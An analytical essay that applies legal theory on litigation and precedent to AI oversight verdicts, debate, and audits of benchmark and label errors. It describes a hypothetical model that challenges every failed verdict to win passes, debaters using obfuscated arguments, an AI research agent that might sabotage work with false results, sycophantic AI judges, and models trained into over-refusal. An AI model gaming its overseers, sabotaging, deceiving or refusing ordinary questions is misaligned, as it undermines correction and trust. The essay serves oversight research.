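Abrams and Chen (2013), in *A Market for Justice*, did the first empirical study of these effects. They obtained records from IMF Australia, the country's largest funder, which had backed 113 cases between 2001 and 2010. The company accepted only about one in seven of the cases it considered (Abrams, *Third-Party Litigation Funding*). Its records included the rejected cases, so Abrams and Chen could compare them with the accepted ones.

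Among cases with published decisions, later courts cited the funded ones 11.0 times on average and the others 4.6 times. Abrams concludes that the company was backing more legally significant cases. In *Can Markets Stimulate Rights?*, Chen (2015) also found that higher courts reversed funded cases less often than comparable ones. Chen attributes this to funders' skill at reducing uncertainty, which leads them to prefer cases that raise new legal questions.

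The comparison cannot show that funding made the cases important, because the company may have selected cases that would have attracted citations anyway. Abrams also notes that few cases had citation data, and a single landmark case can sharply raise the average of a small sample. If nine of ten funded cases had received 4.6 citations each, one case with 69 would have raised the average to 11.0. Citations also don't measure whether a decision made the law more efficient, since later judges cite bad precedents too.

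Abrams and Chen could not observe settlements because Australian parties do not have to report them. To study delays, they compared the company's spending in each state with how the state's courts performed. Where the company spent more, the courts also spent more and resolved fewer cases. The findings on backlogs are less clear. Abrams's summary reports smaller backlogs, while Chen associates funding with backlogs and slower completion. Abrams calls the evidence of slower courts tentative and suggests that the slowdown may be temporary, because clearer precedents could eventually lead more parties to settle.

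Later data suggest that funded cases may be less likely to produce precedents. The Sovereign Wealth Fund Institute's *Litigation Funding*, which favours the practice, cites figures from the law professor Vince Morabito showing that by July 2017, 69 per cent of funded class actions in Australia had settled, compared with 48 per cent of unfunded ones. Funders may choose stronger claims, which defendants are more willing to settle, but whatever the reason, a funded class action was less likely to reach a judgment that could change a rule.

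### Who gets the money

Funding evens out the stakes only if it goes to the weaker side. According to the Columbia Center on Sustainable Investment's *Commodifying Justice* (2026), a report on arbitration between foreign investors and governments, large companies with ample resources now drive much of the funding market, using it to manage risk and free their own capital for other purposes.

Funders also concentrate on particular areas of law. Risk & Insurance's *Litigation Finance Capital Commitments Rebound 23% After Two-Year Contraction* reports that patent cases received 27 per cent of new US commitments in 2025. Anderson's *Demystifying Third-Party Litigation Funding* (2026) uses data from two federal courts that had begun to require parties to disclose their funders, and finds that investors had funded 16 per cent of patent cases in one of them. Anderson also found that the disclosure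 rules led parties to file in other courts, so funding influences where cases are heard as well as which ones go ahead.

A funder and its client may want different things from the same lawsuit. Ivashkiv (2025) describes a dispute between the food distributor Sysco and Burford, which was financing Sysco's claims against its suppliers. In 2022, Sysco wanted to accept an early settlement, partly to protect its relationships with the suppliers, but Burford refused and held out for more money. The litigation continued because they disagreed about the size of the payout, not about what the law should be.

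### Testing whether the rules become less efficient

Stronger parties win more often in most of the appeal courts studied, although their advantage is often small when neither side is a government. Organised parties sometimes choose which cases set precedents, but the evidence does not show how often they succeed. Nor does it show that the resulting rules are less efficient, because none of these studies measured the total cost of harm and precautions under competing rules.

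Abrams suggests an ideal experiment in which one state legalises litigation funding and an otherwise identical state continues to prohibit it. Researchers could use the same design to test how funding affects the efficiency of rules. They would choose legal questions on which courts disagree and check whether courts in the state with funding moved toward the more efficient or the less efficient rules.

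American states would be a better place to test this than Australia, whose High Court maintains a single common law for the whole country. Each state has its own common law, and states have relaxed their restrictions on funding at different times. Minnesota's Supreme Court, for example, abolished the state's prohibition in 2020. Suppose that courts in states that allowed funding changed 20 rules over the next decade and that 8 of the changes reduced total costs, compared with 12 out of 20 in similar states that kept the prohibition. That would be some evidence that funding made the law less efficient, provided that the law in both groups had been changing in similar ways beforehand.

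Researchers would also have to follow cases across state lines. If funded plaintiffs moved their lawsuits to states with favourable judges, as Fon and Parisi's model predicts, the comparison would mix the effect of funding with the effect of choosing a court.

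## Who would challenge an AI oversight judgment, and why

A court must wait for someone to sue, but an AI developer can decide who may challenge a verdict on its system's outputs and what a successful challenger gains. The developer could therefore try to create the conditions that the 1970s argument depends on. Challengers would have to concentrate on wrong verdicts, and reviewers would have to correct more errors than they introduce.

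### How developers store and reuse verdicts

An AI oversight judgment can be as minor as a crowd worker's choice between two chatbot answers or as serious as a decision to stop an AI agent from making a payment. On its own, such a judgment settles one case and sets no rule, like a jury's verdict. It works like a legal rule once a developer stores it as a training label, a grading guideline or a precedent and uses it to judge other outputs.

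Training labels are central to systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. During training, people and AI systems evaluate a model's outputs, and the developer adjusts the model toward outputs that score well (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, 2026). Paying people to grade outputs is expensive, so developers may also train a separate model to predict people's verdicts and do most of the grading. One verdict can then influence many outputs that no person checks. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) describes how annotators mistakenly rewarded evasive answers, which produced models that refused to answer any question near a sensitive subject.

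A grading guideline tells judges how to decide a whole class of cases. In Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, a model compares pairs of answers against written principles, and its preferences become the training signal. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025), five AI judges assessed whether real chatbot conversations complied with 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's principles. For 20 rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half the conversations.

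He et al. note that AI training has no safeguard comparable to review by an appeal court. They propose a program that rewrites ambiguous rules until judges with different styles of interpretation agree more often. The program reopens a rule because judges disagree about it, not because someone who lost complains. As in Barzel's account of unclear rules, the new rule may be clearer but no better than the old one.

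### Proposals to treat verdicts as case law

Other researchers want to reuse verdicts as precedents. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe in *Case Repositories* how to build a collection of them. They started with 33 legal questions that people might ask an AI system, including one from the owner of a mobile game company that sells its users' data. Twenty legal experts identified facts that would affect the right response, such as whether children play the game. A language model then varied these facts to create new questions, and members of the public rated five kinds of response, from a refusal to specific advice. An AI system could consult these ratings when it receives a similar question.

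Chen and Zhang (2023) tested a related method in *Case Law Grounding*, using content moderation and toxicity ratings. A person or a language model retrieves similar past cases, selects the ones that apply and follows their outcomes. In four of the five groups studied, the method matched the group's own judgments significantly more often than written guidelines did. The improvement was 16 to 23 percentage points for people and 21 to 33 for language models, and it was significant only when the precedents were binding. The method treats past verdicts as "a reliable source of truth", so it would also carry wrong verdicts over to later cases.

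Neither method relies on reopening old verdicts. Feng and colleagues plan to add new cases where the collection has no close precedent. Caputo suggests that the public deliberate about how AI systems should act and that its decisions become "fixed points" for later cases. Kolt and colleagues, including Gillian Hadfield, argue that court disputes make the law "more complete over time as precedent accumulates". More complete law covers more questions, but it can still contain bad rules.

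The closest proposal to the relitigation argument is Gilad Abiri's article *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), which describes an "AI Court" that would hear claims that an AI system had violated a publicly adopted constitution. Developers would use the rulings to train new models, and critics could argue that earlier rulings were wrong. Abiri expects this process to refine AI decisions over time. His reasons are changing public values and democratic scrutiny, rather than a tendency for people to challenge wrong rulings more often than right ones. Companies, civil society organisations and citizens would bring most of the cases, so Galanter's concerns about repeat players would probably apply.

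In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) argues that people affected by AI decisions should have a right to an impartial second look. A public register would list appeals, their outcomes and any resulting rule changes. The main aim is for people to accept the system's authority as rightful, which could happen without verdicts becoming more accurate. Abiri also warns that organisations can win deference with procedures that change very little.

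### Matching the parts of the legal argument

These proposals include precedents and sometimes a court, but little about what would lead someone to challenge a wrong verdict. The legal models cover that question, but Rubin, Priest and Goodman wrote about litigants, so applying their reasoning to AI is an inference. The table shows the closest match for each part.

| Legal argument | AI oversight |
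|---|---|
| **Legal rule** | A stored verdict that affects later verdicts |
| **Efficient rule** | A correct verdict |
| **Lawsuit** | A challenge to the verdict |
| **Judge** | The reviewer, who may be a person or an AI system |
| **Current stakes** | What the challenger gains or loses from the verdict on this output |
| **Future stakes** | What the challenger gains or loses when the verdict affects later outputs |
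| **Legal costs** | The reviewer's time and any penalty for a challenge |
| **Settlement** | Usually nothing |

Correct verdicts are only a rough counterpart to efficient rules, because counting errors gives each one the same weight. Passing a dangerous output may do far more harm than failing a harmless one.

### A model that challenges every fail

Suppose a judge has given verdicts on 1,000 outputs: 400 correct passes, 400 correct fails, 100 wrong fails and 100 wrong passes. Training rewards the model for passes and does not penalize challenges. The model will learn to challenge all 500 fails, because any of them might become a pass, and will never challenge a pass.

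A reviewer who is right 90 per cent of the time corrects 90 of the 100 wrong fails but also turns 40 of the 400 correct fails into wrong passes. Total errors drop from 200 to 150, but wrong passes rise from 100 to 140. If the reviewer is right only 75 per cent of the time, 25 wrong fails remain and wrong passes rise to 200, so total errors rise to 225.

The reviewer must be more than 80 per cent accurate to reduce the number of errors, because 400 of the 500 challenged verdicts were correct. A reviewer who upheld every fail without reading it would be right 80 per cent of the time and change nothing. In general, review reduces errors only if the reviewer is more accurate than the verdicts under challenge.

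If a wrong pass does three times as much harm as a wrong fail, even the reviewer who is right 90 per cent of the time increases the total harm of the errors from 400 to 430. The reviewer would need to be right more than about 92 per cent of the time to reduce it.

The reviewed verdicts could also distort later training. They would include 630 passes, although only 500 of the outputs were acceptable, so a model trained on them would probably become too permissive.

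This model has no particular incentive to challenge wrong verdicts, because it gains as much from overturning a correct fail as from overturning a wrong one. Priest's litigants, by contrast, have more reason to challenge inefficient rules because those rules cause them larger losses. A penalty for each challenge might help. Suppose the model earns 1 point for a successful challenge and loses 0.2 points for every challenge, successful or not. With the 90 per cent reviewer, challenging a wrong fail would earn 0.7 points on average, while challenging a correct one would lose 0.1. If the model could tell them apart, it would challenge only the 100 wrong fails, and total errors would drop to 110.

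Legal costs discourage weak lawsuits in much the same way. But the fee works only if the model can recognise which of its outputs should have failed, and it gives the model no reason to report the 100 outputs that wrongly passed.

### Users who complain and auditors who sample

An injured user has a reason to challenge a judgment that wrongly passed the model's behavior, while the model would not challenge it. Priest's argument seems to apply best here, because people are more likely to complain about a large loss than a small one.

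Suppose users challenge 40 passes, of which 20 are wrong and 20 are correct but disappointing. The 90 per cent reviewer corrects 18 errors and introduces 2, leaving 184 errors. These 40 reviews remove 16 errors on net, whereas the model's challenges removed 50 in 500 reviews. Even the 75 per cent reviewer would reduce the total to 190, because only half of the challenged verdicts were correct.

The other 80 wrong passes would remain. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that people may stay silent because they do not know the procedure or fear that complaining will disadvantage them. Few objections are therefore weak evidence that a system works well, just as a lack of lawsuits could indicate a bad rule in Landes and Posner's model.

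Some of the people harmed will not know there was a verdict. If an AI system helps a user write a convincing scam email, the user has no complaint, and the victim does not know that an AI judge approved the output. Others may not bother to complain because, like the households in the pollution example, each loses too little. This may be true of people who receive needlessly evasive answers, although their total loss is large.

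An auditor who picks verdicts at random has no stake in any of them. If the auditor sends 500 of the 1,000 verdicts to the 90 per cent accurate reviewer, the sample will contain about 100 errors before review and 50 afterwards. Total errors fall to 150, the same as when the model challenged 500 fails, so the model's challenges were no better at finding errors than random selection. They also left 140 wrong passes, compared with about 75 under the random audit.

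A random sample can also be used to estimate how many verdicts are wrong. The reviewer who is right 90 per cent of the time would disagree with about 26 per cent of the sample, made up of nine-tenths of the wrong verdicts and one-tenth of the correct ones. Someone who knew the reviewer's accuracy could use that figure to estimate the true error rate, which is 20 per cent here. Courts have no such sample, so judges must rely on the skewed evidence that Hadfield described.

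An auditor is much less useful against rare, serious errors. If one verdict in 10,000 is dangerously wrong, a sample of 500 has about a 5 per cent chance of including one. Someone harmed by the error is more likely to notice it.

### Debate between models with opposed rewards

A developer can also give the model an opponent, so that one model gains when an output passes and the other gains when it fails. Together they will challenge all 1,000 verdicts. The table compares this arrangement with the others.

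| Who challenges | Verdicts reviewed | Wrong passes (90% reviewer) | Wrong fails (90% reviewer) | Total errors (90% reviewer) | Total errors (75% reviewer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody** | 0 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| **One model, against every fail** | 500 | 140 | 10 | 150 | 225 |
| **Users, against 40 passes** | 40 | 82 | 102 | 184 | 190 |
| **Random auditor** | 500 | 75 | 75 | 150 | 225 |
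| **Two opposed models** | 1,000 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 250 |

Opposed rewards prevent errors from shifting in one direction, but they do not compensate for an inaccurate reviewer. With the 75 per cent reviewer, the two models produce the worst result in the table because they send everything to review. The reason to give the model an opponent is that the opponent's arguments might make the reviewer more accurate. If they raised accuracy from 75 to 90 per cent, total errors would fall from 250 to 100.

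Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a contest of this kind in *AI safety via debate*, though as a training method, not an appeals process. Two models play a zero-sum game in which they answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.

In one example, two models debate where a traveller should go on holiday. One suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge might not have thought of either point. The debate ends when one model concedes because it predicts that another statement would not change the judge's mind.

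The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. Suppose a model gives 78,500 as the number of primes below one million, when the correct number is 78,498. Its opponent asks for separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If the two counts add up to 78,500, at least one must be wrong, and the opponent picks a wrong one and repeats the request for that half. After about 20 rounds, only one number is in dispute, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

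A judge with limited computing time could use debate between perfect players to answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with limited memory and unlimited time. A judge who could only check a proposed answer could answer only questions in NP, a class most computer scientists believe is smaller. Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy, since human judges make mistakes and real models do not play perfectly.

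Debate balances the stakes more reliably than litigation does, but this also removes the incentives that Rubin and Goodman relied on. Rubin's litigants had a joint gain to pursue, and one of Goodman's had more to win than the other, but neither is true of two debaters. This suggests that the truth can prevail only if it is easier to argue for than a falsehood, as Irving and colleagues claim it is.

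Later work has identified situations in which this may not hold. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) describes the problem of "obfuscated arguments", which Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano identified in 2020. A debater on the wrong side can make an argument so long and complicated that its opponent has no simple rebuttal. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed a newer form of debate, called prover-estimator debate, to avoid this problem. One model breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each one is to be true.

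*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models argue more persuasively for positions that match their beliefs. This should help the correct side when those beliefs are accurate. But if both debaters share a mistaken belief, the correct side will have the weaker advocate even though the two sides' rewards are equal.

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) consider an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the research, for instance by producing false results. The company would use debate to train the agent to be honest and would continue the training after deployment. Their safety case requires guarantees that the training explores the agent's possible behaviour well enough, and they list research problems that would have to be solved before it became compelling.

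### Biased reviewers

The legal models suggest that a biased reviewer can undo the benefit of well-chosen challenges. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found one such bias in a study of 4,551 judgments by AI overseers on compliance tasks. Elaborate records of the procedure behind a piece of work made some overseers confidently reject correct work, though the records did not make overseers miss errors. A test that measured only overall accuracy would not have revealed this bias.

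The effect of a reviewer's bias depends on who brings the challenges. Suppose two reviewers each average 90 per cent on a test with equal numbers of correct and wrong fails. The strict reviewer upholds 98 per cent of the correct fails and overturns 82 per cent of the wrong ones. The lenient reviewer's rates are 82 and 98 per cent. When the model challenges all 500 fails, the strict reviewer leaves 126 errors and the lenient one leaves 174. If a challenger contested every pass instead, these totals would be reversed.

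The reviewer should also be independent of the original judge. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* recommends checking that a different judge re-examines the case. An AI reviewer trained on the same labels as the original judge may repeat that judge's mistakes, even if it is a separate system.

### Failed challenges that entrench a verdict

Rubin's model differs from Landes and Posner's on whether a failed challenge strengthens a rule. Recent evidence suggests AI judges could behave as either model describes.

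In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models borderline refund, warranty and claim requests, each with three similar past cases. In one request, a guest wanted a refund because the hot water in a rented flat ran out after ten minutes. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved it in none of six attempts when the past cases were shown as denied, and in all six when the same cases were shown as approved.

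Across all the requests, changing the recorded decisions from denials to approvals raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 39 percentage points. Three other models also followed the recorded decisions. Yao and colleagues found no such effect in the remaining three, which included the largest Claude and GPT models in the study. A warning that past decisions might be wrong reduced the effect on DeepSeek to 22 points.

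These models were deciding customers' requests, not judging AI outputs, but by inference an AI judge that consults stored verdicts could be influenced in the same way. If the developer stored each unsuccessful challenge as a further precedent, a wrong verdict that survived review would become harder to overturn. The developer could avoid this by not storing failed challenges or by hiding past verdicts from the reviewer, options that courts seldom have.

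When a high court overrules a precedent, lower courts can apply the new rule in their next case. But correcting a training label after a successful challenge does not change a model that has already learned from the old one, and *Public Constitutional AI* notes that constantly retraining deployed models is not practical.

### The absence of settlement

Settlement affects which disputes reach court, but two debating models have no reason to settle, because any deal that helped one would hurt the other. A single model that challenges verdicts that it failed has no opponent to bargain with. Wrong verdicts will therefore reach review more often than correct ones only if something else makes challengers more likely to contest them, such as a user's loss or a fee for weak challenges.

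Complaints against a company are an exception. Suppose a user loses $50 because of a wrong "pass" verdict, and correcting it would require the company to pay 1,000 other users the same amount. The company could refund the $50 if the user agrees to drop the complaint, and the verdict would stand. Repeat players in litigation similarly settle to avoid an unfavourable precedent. A regulator could stop companies from avoiding review this way by requiring an outside reviewer to examine the verdict even after the user accepts a refund.

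## What happens when only contested judgments are re-examined

The example with 1,000 verdicts assumed a known number of errors. In practice, people find errors by re-examining verdicts, and they usually re-examine only those that someone has contested or a program has flagged. Nobody appears to have tested how well this works for AI oversight judgments as a whole. But medical laboratories, dataset auditors and health insurers re-examine contested judgments, and a few studies have also checked the uncontested ones.

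### Retesting the samples on which two tests disagree

Suppose a laboratory checks the accuracy of a new test for an infection by running it and an established test on the same samples. It treats the established test's results as correct, but some of the disagreements come from errors in the established test. In a method called discrepant analysis, the laboratory uses a third test to settle the disagreements and does not recheck the samples on which the first two tests agreed.

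*Prevalence of Chlamydia infection among women visiting a gynaecology outpatient department* used this method to evaluate a new DNA test. Retesting the samples with conflicting results raised the test's estimated specificity, the share of uninfected people who test negative, from 88.6 to 93.6 per cent. Its estimated sensitivity, the share of infected people who test positive, rose from 93.6 to 94.5 per cent.

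In *The Lancet* in 1996, the statistician Alula Hadgu criticised discrepant analysis for favouring the new test. Every disagreement initially counts as an error by the new test, so retesting can only lower its error count or leave it unchanged. If both tests make the same mistake, they agree, and nobody retests the sample.

The table shows how this can happen with 1,000 samples, 100 of them from infected people. The third test is always right.

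| Result | Infected | Not infected | Retested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both tests positive** | 75 | 10 | No |
| **Only the new test positive** | 5 | 20 | Yes |
| **Only the established test positive** | 5 | 10 | Yes |
| **Both tests negative** | 15 | 860 | No |

The new test detects 80 of the 100 infections, so its true sensitivity is 80 per cent. The established test is positive for 100 samples, and the new test is positive for 85 of those, so its estimated sensitivity is 85 per cent. After the retests, the laboratory counts 95 samples as infected: the 85 on which both tests were positive and the 10 that the third test confirmed. The new test is positive for 90 of these, so the estimate rises to 95 per cent. Every retest was correct, but together they moved the estimate further from the truth. The new test made 50 errors in all, and the retests missed 25 of them because the established test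 made the same ones.

Tests often make the same errors because they share a weakness, such as missing infections with few bacteria. A third test used to settle a disagreement may have that weakness too. In *A retrospective evaluation of the Euroarray STI-11 multiplex system*, a new test for sexually transmitted infections disagreed with the reference result in 53 of 313 samples. A third test on 52 of them agreed with the new test in 34 cases and with the reference in 18. But the third test used the same DNA preparation, so a badly prepared sample could have made its result wrong as well.

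Laboratories have continued to use the method. *Clinical Performance of the Xpert® CT/NG Test* reports a sensitivity of 100 per cent for chlamydia in urine, after DNA sequencing of the samples on which two tests disagreed. That figure is correct only if the two tests never missed the same infection.

A laboratory could avoid most of the bias by also retesting a random sample of the agreements. In the example, retesting a tenth of the 960 agreements should reveal two or three shared errors, which implies about 25 in total. The estimate would be rough, but a laboratory that uses only discrepant analysis assumes there are no shared errors. An AI developer that consults a person only when two AI judges disagree makes the same assumption.

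### Audits of labels that a program has flagged

Machine-learning datasets contain many stored judgments, such as a label that identifies the animal in a photograph. Checking every label is expensive, so auditors often use a program to flag the doubtful ones and ask people to check only those.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, audited ten popular datasets this way. Their program flagged labels that conflicted with a trained model's predictions, and five crowd workers checked each flagged item sent for review. On average, 51 per cent of the flagged labels were wrong. In the validation set of ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, the workers confirmed 2,916 errors among 5,440 flagged labels, suggesting an error rate of about 6 per cent across the set's 50,000 images.

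Experts then reviewed a flagged and an unflagged image from nearly every ImageNet category. They found label errors in 41 per cent of the flagged images and 16 per cent of the unflagged ones. But unflagged images were so much more numerous in the whole set that they contained at least two-thirds of the errors. Northcutt and colleagues raised their estimate of the set's error rate from 6 per cent to about 20 per cent.

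That estimate depends on what counts as an error. More than half of the errors in the unflagged images were in photographs that showed two categories, so the original label was incomplete rather than simply false. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) have since re-annotated the whole validation set and found that about 12 per cent of the original labels were incorrect. This is lower than the experts' estimate but still twice the rate estimated from the flagged labels.

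Flagging also tends to find some kinds of error more easily than others. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026), at least 93 per cent of flagged labels were wrong on average in tests on three image datasets. But on a dataset with real human mistakes, the flagging program found 54 per cent of the errors between unrelated categories and only 28 per cent of those between similar ones. Flagging can therefore miss many errors, especially subtle ones, even when most of the labels it flags are wrong.

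More recent audits cover the benchmarks that developers use to compare language models. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected answers from 114 models to about 21,000 questions. Their method flags a question if stronger models are more likely than weaker ones to reject the official answer. Of the 874 flagged questions, 81 per cent had a wrong answer or no single defensible one, compared with 3 per cent of the unflagged questions. This is much better than the ImageNet audit's result. Even so, at that rate the roughly 18,000 unflagged questions would include about 550 faulty ones, more than two-fifths of the total.

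The 3 per cent may also be too low. GPT-5.4 decided which official answers were wrong, using the judgments of several strong models, so if those models made the same error as an official answer, both the flagging and the checking could have missed it. Land and Bikel also found that developers had treated the original answers as settled and copied old errors into new benchmarks, much as a bad precedent can spread to new disputes.

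At least one audit has included a check of items it did not flag. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) examined a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks for inconsistencies. Reviewers who could not see the audit's conclusions rechecked 90 tasks, including 40 that the audit had passed. They found two false alarms and no missed problems. That is reassuring, although if 5 per cent of the passed tasks were faulty, a sample of 40 would still have about a 13 per cent chance of containing no errors.

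### Errors that survive public complaints

A program can flag items that no person would think to contest. Some evidence on complaints from people comes from BIRD, a benchmark that tests whether AI systems can turn questions into database queries. In *SALUS*, Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026) checked a random sample of 200 of BIRD's official answers and found that 68 were wrong.

BIRD's developers had released a revised version in November 2025. Five doctoral students and engineers from industry led the review, using a year of feedback from the benchmark's users. Those users had good reason to complain about errors, because a wrong official answer penalises a system that gets the question right, and small differences in score decide a system's rank. Yet the revision left 47 of the 68 wrong answers in the random sample unchanged, more than two-thirds.

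The study does not show how many of the 47 errors users had reported. Some may have survived because nobody complained, and others because reviewers rejected a valid complaint. Random checks would help with the first problem and better reviewers with the second.

### Benchmark tasks that models keep failing

Another way to choose cases is to re-examine those a model fails, as if the model had challenged every verdict against it. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming tasks, each graded by tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that one of its models did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4 per cent of the audited tasks had serious flaws.

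That is 82 tasks, or 16 per cent of the whole benchmark, even if the other 362 are all sound. The research group Epoch AI had estimated that 5 to 10 per cent of the tasks were invalid. The two figures may reflect different standards. The audit also could not establish a rate for the whole benchmark, because it left out the tasks that the model usually passed.

The tasks it left out may also have different flaws. Most of the problems OpenAI found were tests that rejected correct solutions, for example for not using a function name that the instructions never mentioned. A test that is too lenient accepts faulty solutions, so looking only at failures is unlikely to reveal it. Removing only the overly strict tests would make the benchmark more lenient overall.

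OpenAI later audited a replacement benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, with a filter that examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents and a researcher reviewed the flagged tasks and judged 200 broken, while engineers who reviewed them separately judged 249 broken. This audit did identify lenient tests, which the engineers chose as the most common problem for 9.4 per cent of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1 per cent in the agents' review.

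OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken, counting the 445 unflagged tasks as sound. If 10 per cent of those 445 were also broken, the broken share would be between 33 and 40 per cent, depending on which review of the flagged tasks was right.

The table compares the audits that reported the results for flagged items. What counts as an error differs between them.

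| Audit | What triggered the review | Flagged items with errors | Unflagged items with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ImageNet** (Northcutt and colleagues) | A program doubted the label | 41% | 16% |
| **Seven language-model benchmarks** (Land and Bikel) | Stronger models rejected the official answer more often | 81% | 3% |
| **SWE-bench Verified** (OpenAI) | A model did not consistently solve the task | 59% | Not checked |
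| **SWE-Bench Pro** (OpenAI) | An automated filter suspected a flaw | 70% or 87% | Not checked |

Flags help find errors. The two audits that checked unflagged items also show that the error rate among flagged items does not reliably predict how many errors remain among unflagged ones.

### AI judges that abandon correct answers

When someone contests a verdict, an AI reviewer may change it because the objection is good or simply because somebody objected. Researchers call the habit of deferring to users "sycophancy".

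Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested eight language models on multiple-choice questions about medicine, logic and other subjects. After a model answered, a simulated user objected and proposed an answer from a different model. The original answer was correct in about half of the cases. When it was wrong, the proposed answer was always correct, so a model that accepted it corrected its error.

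Some objections included the other model's full reasoning, and others gave only its answer. In another version, the model saw both answers side by side and judged between them, without a user pressing it to change its mind. The table shows the average results. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the share of contested answers that must be wrong before the objections do more good than harm.

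| Form of the objection | Wrong answers corrected | Correct answers abandoned | Break-even share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A flat assertion of the other answer** | 92.9% | 75.7% | 45% |
| **The other answer with full reasoning** | 66.4% | 45.2% | 41% |
| **"Are you sure?" with the other answer** | 64.5% | 42.5% | 40% |
| **Both answers side by side** | 55.7% | 31.1% | 36% |
| **The other answer alone, in neutral wording** | 31.7% | 16.4% | 34% |

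The models were always more likely to give up a wrong answer than a correct one, so they were not simply deferring. But the most effective way to get a model to change its answer was to tell it what the answer should be, without giving a reason. This also made the average model abandon three-quarters of its correct answers.

The objections looked useful in the experiment because half of the original answers were wrong. Suppose instead that 200 of 1,000 verdicts are wrong and someone contests them all with full reasoning. At the average rates, the reviewer would correct 133 errors but abandon 362 correct verdicts, so the number of wrong verdicts would rise from 200 to 429. Objections would reduce errors only if challengers concentrated on wrong verdicts enough that these made up more than about 41 per cent of those contested.

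Models differed widely. With full reasoning, GPT-4.1 abandoned 23.5 per cent of its correct answers and Llama 3.3 abandoned 80.3 per cent. Much stronger models have since appeared, and they may abandon fewer. The questions were also probably harder than average, because two models had disagreed on them, so the example may exaggerate how often a reviewer would abandon an easy verdict.

Kim and Khashabi recommend presenting a disagreement as a comparison in a new session. With this change, most of the models abandoned fewer correct answers. A developer could apply the same idea to appeals by hiding which answer was the original verdict and which came from the challenger.

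### Debate before a weaker judge

An opponent who defends the original verdict might also keep a reviewer from being misled by a bad objection. Studies of debate test this by having two AI advocates argue before a judge who knows less than they do.

Experiments in 2023 and 2024 compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge can question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises three of them, by Michael, Khan, Kenton and their colleagues. Judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. In one study, many human judges went wrong because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, the opponent would have a reason to point this out.

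The newest results are less consistent. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recorded judges' beliefs before and after each debate, to separate the debate's effect from what they already knew. Human judges improved from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent in one setting, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent. The fall could be due to chance, and in most settings debate gave AI judges no gain comparable to the humans'.

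The gap in ability between the judge and the debaters also matters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 comparison of four oversight games in which a weaker system had to supervise a stronger one. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap, but success rates in all four games fell as the stronger system improved.

Like any reviewer, a judge aided by debate will reduce errors only if the original verdicts were less accurate than the judge's own. The human judges were still wrong in more than 40% of cases after the debate. The debate studies also cannot show whether challengers contest the right verdicts, because the researchers chose the questions and assigned two opposing advocates to each.

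### Appeals against denied medical care

Health insurance offers evidence on appeals by people with a personal stake. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans within Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for older people. They require patients to get some treatments approved in advance, and some insurers use AI to review the requests. The published figures do not separate AI-assisted denials from others.

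The health policy organisation KFF reports in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 per cent of those appealed.

Appeals reversed about 380,000 denials, or 9 per cent of the total. The share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 9 per cent, if patients appealed every wrong denial, to 98 per cent, if every denial that nobody appealed was also wrong. The reversal rate of about 80 per cent among appealed denials cannot be applied to all denials because, as in Priest and Klein's account of trials, the people who pursue a dispute are not a random sample of those who have one.

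A reversal does not always mean the original decision was a mistake. KFF notes that the first request may have lacked documents the doctor supplied later. Medicare Advantage insurers also have a reason to reconsider carefully, because a denial they uphold goes automatically to an independent reviewer.

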